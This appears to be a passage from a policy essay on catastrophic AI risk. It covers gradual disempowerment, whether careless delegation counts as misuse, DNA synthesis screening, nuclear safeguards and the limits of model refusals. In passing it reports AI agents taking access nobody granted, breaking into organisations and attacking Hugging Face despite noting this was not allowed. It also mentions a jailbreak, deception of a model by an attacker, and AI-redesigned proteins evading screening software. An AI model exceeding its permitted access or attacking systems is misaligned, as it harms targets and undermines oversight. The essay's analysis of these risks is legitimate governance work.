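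The argument starts from the reasons why institutions serve people at all. Laws and elections are part of it, but institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. AI could remove that need step by step:

1. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because the AI is cheaper. Its competitors do the same or lose business.
2. People earn a smaller share of the economy's income from work, and a strike no longer stops very much.
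3. The state collects most of its taxes from AI companies and uses AI for administration, policing and defence, so it has less reason to keep its citizens content.
4. Citizens and officials rely on AI for news, advice and analysis, which makes it harder for them to notice what they have lost or to organise against it.

These losses would reinforce one another, because wealth buys political influence and politicians write the rules for business. A firm that kept its human managers would fall behind, and a country that opted out might too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more severe version, in which AI takes over so many jobs that people can no longer afford to meet their basic needs. It classifies the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents together.

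One objection draws on *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which finds that accounts of gradual disempowerment depend on the assumption, stated or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled, or if companies kept paying people to do the last few per cent of each job, as Timothy B. Lee expects, workers would keep some bargaining power.

A slow change also gives people time to react. While governments still depend on voters, voters could press them to tax AI companies or give every citizen a share in those companies. Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison. Many governments that rely on oil revenue collect little tax from their people and allow them little say, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive even if the government stops depending on its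 citizens, though that dependence helped create them. Kulveit and colleagues don't think the outcome is inevitable either, but they expect preventing it to take international coordination and major changes to society.

It is also unclear who would hold power. If AI systems faithfully did what their owners wanted, the owners would form an oligarchy, a bad but familiar outcome that some of them might well have wanted. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that owners face competition too, and that a board which kept overruling a better-informed AI would soon lose money. How far this would go is hard to test in advance, because the early stages would look much like previous waves of automation, after which most people eventually became richer.

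Kulveit and colleagues call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe. It would not by itself kill millions, but millions could die if, for example, the systems people no longer controlled stopped feeding them.

### Would it help to call this misuse?

The cases differ in what people hand over, so they bear differently on the critics' position. The last column shows whether a competent safety reviewer would have objected at the time, which is the test used earlier.

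| What people hand over | Does anyone mean the catastrophe? | Does a person carry out the final act? | Would a reviewer have objected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of weapons, which then turn a border clash into a war | No, though commanders mean to kill some soldiers | No | Probably |
| Detection of a nuclear attack, which turns out to be a false alarm | A leader means to kill millions, in supposed retaliation | Yes | Yes, if nobody could check the alarm |
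| The nuclear launch itself | No | No | Almost certainly |
| Millions of ordinary jobs and official decisions | No | There is no single final act | Probably not, at any one step |

The intent claim holds only in the false alarm case, and only because the leader means to kill. The hands claim fails wherever a machine can fire by itself. The upstream claim holds in every case. It is informative for nuclear weapons because a small number of officials would have to make an identifiable decision to automate a launch, and most of their governments have promised not to. In the slow case, it means only that people made choices, including ones as ordinary as a dentist buying better scheduling software.

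A defender of the thesis could still call all of these delegations misuse. Almost every AI catastrophe would then involve misuse, but only because the word would no longer distinguish a terrorist from a general who trusted his radar, or from the dentist. The usual remedies for misuse also wouldn't fit these cases. AI companies look for malicious customers and ban them, which would not stop people who meant no harm.

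Extending "misuse" only to recklessness, where someone knows of a serious danger and goes ahead anyway, would keep more of the word's meaning. The word would then cover a government that connected an AI to its missiles after pledging to keep humans in control, and perhaps an army that gave its officers 20 seconds per target. It would leave out an officer who believed a convincing false alarm, and nearly everyone involved in gradual disempowerment. The claim that AI catastrophes require malice or recklessness would then be open to disproof, and it would be false if Kulveit and colleagues are right that ordinary incentives can lead to catastrophe.

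## Would guarding dangerous materials and weapons be enough?

A disaster could begin with a terrorist, a trusting officer or an AI that nobody told to attack, and people usually won't know in advance which. An obvious response is to guard the pathogens, warheads and valves against anyone or anything that might use them. Critics who think AI can't cause a catastrophe without human help often conclude that society should protect dangerous materials rather than AI models.

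The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case for something similar in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They want the main defences against misuse to be where attackers try to use a model's answers, rather than in the model itself.

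### What a model can't know

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that the harm in an answer depends on what someone does with it, which the model often can't know. Their example is a phishing attack on an employee of a large company. The attacker needs a persuasive email and information that the employee has posted online. A marketing firm might ask a model for the same things. Only the attacker's own software combines the answers into an attack, so a model that refused such requests would mostly refuse marketers. The developer could give the model more information about each user, but the system would then hold a lot of private data that somebody could steal.

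Email filters, safer browsers and staff training avoid this problem because they work against the attack whether a person or an AI wrote the email. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the stages where people buy materials and suppliers screen orders.

Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes this problem from jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Developers might someday prevent jailbreaks, but that wouldn't stop the phishing attacker, who never has to ask for anything forbidden. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some value in training models to refuse, because it slows down casual attackers.

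This argument is convincing for emails, which millions of people write for good reasons. It is weaker for requests few people have an innocent reason to make, such as asking how to make a virus spread more easily. Even then the purpose can be unclear, as with the grant application that Anthropic's filter blocked in May 2026.

The company that runs a model also has information that the model lacks. GTG-1002 misled Claude about the purpose of its hacking, but Anthropic still detected the campaign, presumably because it could examine the whole series of requests instead of one at a time. Monitoring by the company is therefore a third safeguard, alongside the model's refusals and defences at the target.

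### How DNA screening works

A chokepoint is a step that an attacker must pass and a defender can guard. A good one is hard to bypass and lets the defender recognise an attacker without stopping everyone else. Buying synthetic DNA is the standard example in biology. Someone building a virus from its genetic sequence needs the genetic material, which many laboratories order from specialised companies.

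ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes screening as a security check on orders for genetic sequences. The supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer seems suspicious, and then fulfils, delays or rejects the order.

Suppliers need to check both orders and customers. Suppose they receive a million orders a year, one of them malicious, and their software catches 99% of dangerous orders but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would produce about 10,000 false alarms for one real threat. Someone would have to investigate them all, but checking who the customer is and what the order is for would probably clear most of them quickly.

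The rules in late 2026 differ a good deal:

- **United States.** The White House issued a national policy on 5 November. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027.
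- **United Kingdom.** The government published guidance in 2024, but suppliers don't have to follow it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, ministers are considering a law that would make laboratories check customers and report worrying requests.
- **European Union.** The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory. A proposal like this binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

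So none of the three seems to require every supplier to screen every customer yet. The American policy is the strictest in force. An institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years because of one researcher's violation. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must not run any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

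Under the 2024 American framework, DNA suppliers could choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The government's standards institute, NIST, will now test the software and try to defeat it. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on a story in *Science*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

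### One lax supplier

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how many suppliers screen. ChinaTalk reports that many of the major ones screen voluntarily and that others don't. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This self-reported figure measures capacity, so the share of companies that screen could be much lower.

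Even an accurate figure for the percentage of suppliers that screen orders would be a poor measure of safety, because attackers can choose their supplier. If four out of five suppliers screened, an attacker who looked for a lax one might still never face a check. Getting the last few suppliers to screen may therefore matter more than getting the first few dozen to do so.

In the earlier invented model, an AI tool raised the rate of attacks from one every 20 years to one every two years. Screening that stopped nine out of ten of them would bring the rate back to one every 20 years. If half of the attackers could find a supplier that didn't screen, the rate would be about one every four years.

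The American screening policy doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes that suppliers will find it simplest to screen everybody. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may do so, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

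Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy applies only in the United States and doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use or other ways of altering DNA. She considers screening necessary but would also spend more on vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would close the first gap. It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). By mid-November, Congress had passed neither this bill nor a similar one in the House.

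A national law wouldn't cover every foreign supplier, and according to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread anyway, because foreign companies that want to sell in the United States would have to follow them. That gives suppliers with American customers a strong reason to screen, but it doesn't affect suppliers that don't sell there.

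The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed a June 2026 open letter asking for compulsory screening. They may well be sincere, but other companies would mostly pay for this safety measure.

### A gap in the software

AI can make it harder for screening software to recognise dangerous sequences. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign proteins that screeners look for, and some of the new versions got past the software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that these were computer tests, which didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Before the study appeared, the screening companies released fixes that caught more of the redesigned proteins, but not all of them.

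Software security works in roughly the same way. Researchers find a flaw, tell the companies privately, and publish after the repair. The result is encouraging because the defenders found this flaw first, but they may not find the next one first. Suppliers also have to install each update, and a screener certified in 2026 may not catch what design tools produce in 2028.

The gap matters most for experts, or for an AI with access to a laboratory, because an altered protein may not work and someone would have to test it.

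### Uranium, germs and code

Nuclear weapons are the best argument for guarding materials. In their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain that nuclear controls are at least somewhat enforceable because it is hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium. Even so, those controls have required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

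The guards can also fail. In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists got through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outside of a building that stores much of America's weapons-grade uranium. They didn't get in, and they couldn't have built a bomb if they had. An attacker has to get past several barriers, so the failure of one doesn't necessarily lead to disaster.

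Biological materials are much harder to guard, because they grow, occur in nature and look like any other laboratory sample. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious samples but have no standard way to identify them, and that officials have found unlicensed laboratories by accident. For years the US Defense Department mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to laboratories in several states and other countries. Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that physical obstacles still matter in biology but are getting weaker.

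Software has no material to lock up, and anyone with a copy of a program can make another, so defenders have to protect the systems that a program might attack. Kapoor and Narayanan think the history of automated tools for finding software flaws is reassuring. These tools have long searched for flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anybody could download them. Defenders used the same tools to find and repair flaws, and had the advantage of knowing their own systems.

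They admit that attackers were well ahead for a time on the early internet, when a 15-year-old could take down major websites. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices at real risk. Waiting for defenders to catch up again would be much riskier with a power grid than with a website.

### What safeguards at the model add

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* notes that some people who study AI governance think certain answers are harmful in any context and that developers can prevent them most efficiently, though the paper largely sides with critics of this view. A model's refusal also protects against methods that bypass every chokepoint. If Gronvall is right that there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering it, checks on DNA orders can't stop those methods, but a model that won't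 explain them at least doesn't make them easier.

AI companies use refusals, account bans and limits on who may use their strongest models, and they decide how strict to be partly by rating their models' capabilities. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that governments should be able to test a model's biological abilities before its release, so that they don't have to decide about access under pressure.

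In June 2026, the White House restricted AI models under pressure. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that Amazon told the White House on 12 June about a jailbreak in Anthropic's model Fable. The White House then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and its sister model Mythos. Anthropic couldn't easily apply this rule, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Lawfare reports that officials also blocked the release of an OpenAI model, and that they lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of the month. Governments can restrict a model quickly, but here their response to a single jailbreak also cut off every hospital and security team using the withdrawn models.

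Refusals are also largely voluntary. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits several companies with adding restrictions but finds that the industry often doesn't restrict models that earn a lot of money.

The most serious limit comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Their developers can't ban a user, watch for suspicious patterns or take the model back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that favours openness where people can manage the risks, accepts that openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* expresses hope that developers will find safeguards that are hard to remove, so that open models wouldn't need restrictions.

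Open models are not far behind closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and what the public can use at a few months at most. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and AISI gave a range of four to eight months. These estimates are about general ability, and the gap could be larger in biology if developers leave dangerous material out of the training data.

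Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that if restrictions can gain only a few months, the urgent task is to strengthen society's defences. That follows, but a few months help more in some fields than in others. In computer security, a company that gets the best model first can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good, and it can do this again with every new model. In biology, once an open model is good enough to guide a novice through the work, having a better closed model doesn't help. A delay there is useful mainly if somebody uses it to work on screening, vaccines or surveillance for new diseases.

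They also worry about liberty, because keeping dangerous abilities out of reach permanently would require governments to restrict open models, control releases and perhaps decide what researchers may publish. They compare this with American attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s, which would have weakened the technology that now protects online banking and which the government later abandoned. The comparison is fair for AI that finds software flaws, since defenders need it too, but less so for detailed help with making a pathogen, which protects hardly anybody.

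But downstream defences have political problems of their own. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that strengthening society takes money and cooperation from many agencies, and that the US government isn't good at this. For example, even DNA screening, a fairly popular policy, came 15 months after its official deadline. A plan to protect materials instead of models could easily leave both unprotected for years.

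### Measures and the routes they block

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse also protect against misaligned AI, and many do. A supplier that rejects orders for dangerous genetic sequences stops both terrorists and AIs, without having to know which placed the order. RAND's recommendations, such as pandemic surveillance and fewer warheads, are useful for the same reason.

It is not true of measures that depend on somebody's intentions. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each measure works against four routes to disaster.

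| Measure | Malicious person | Misaligned AI | Unwitting helper | Careless delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the DNA sequence | Yes, if the software recognises it | Yes, if the software recognises it | Yes, if the software recognises it | No |
| Checking the customer | Yes, unless he has a good cover | Poorly, if it works through a real laboratory | Poorly, since the customer is genuine | No |
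| Guarding nuclear material | Yes | Yes | Mostly, if nobody may handle it alone | No, since governments already have warheads |
| Repairing software and keeping manual controls | Yes | Yes | Partly, since a deceived employee already has access | Partly, since staff can take over |
| Policing and punishment | Partly, but not if he expects to die | Poorly | Poorly, since he sees no crime | Partly, if the law punishes recklessness |
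| Refusals and account bans | Partly, and only on closed models | No, since it can act without a user's request | Poorly, if his task looks harmless | No |
| Testing and monitoring AI agents | A little | Yes, if the tests catch the problem | Yes, if monitors notice the AI's lies | Partly |
| Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions | No | Partly | No | Yes |

DNA suppliers' customer checks work because most people who want to kill can't give a good answer when asked what the DNA is for. The checks can fail if an AI has deceived an honest researcher about his project, because he will explain the order as convincingly as he would for a legitimate one.

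Punishment works even less well, because it deters only those who fear it. Someone who helps unwittingly has no reason to fear it, and nobody knows how to make an AI fear it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was not allowed but went ahead anyway. The law can still deter the people who run the AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make other companies more careful with their tests, even if the state loses.

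Testing and monitoring the AI itself is the only measure in the table aimed at the source of a misaligned AI's behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because an organisation would try a system on less important work before trusting it with anything dangerous, and an AI that took instructions too literally would fail those trials. This is a reasonable account of how a careful company gives an AI access, but OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed, so defences at the target aren't enough on their own.

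In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan himself calls the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example from AI that improves itself. Downstream defences take years to build, so a sudden jump in AI's abilities would be most dangerous where people had been relying on those defences to be ready in time.

Guarding materials does least to prevent catastrophes caused by careless delegation. A president who orders a launch because of a false alarm is authorized to use the codes, so the guards would let him in. Gradual disempowerment doesn't involve a dangerous material at all. To address these dangers, governments need rules about which decisions they may hand to a machine and how much time a person must have to question its advice.
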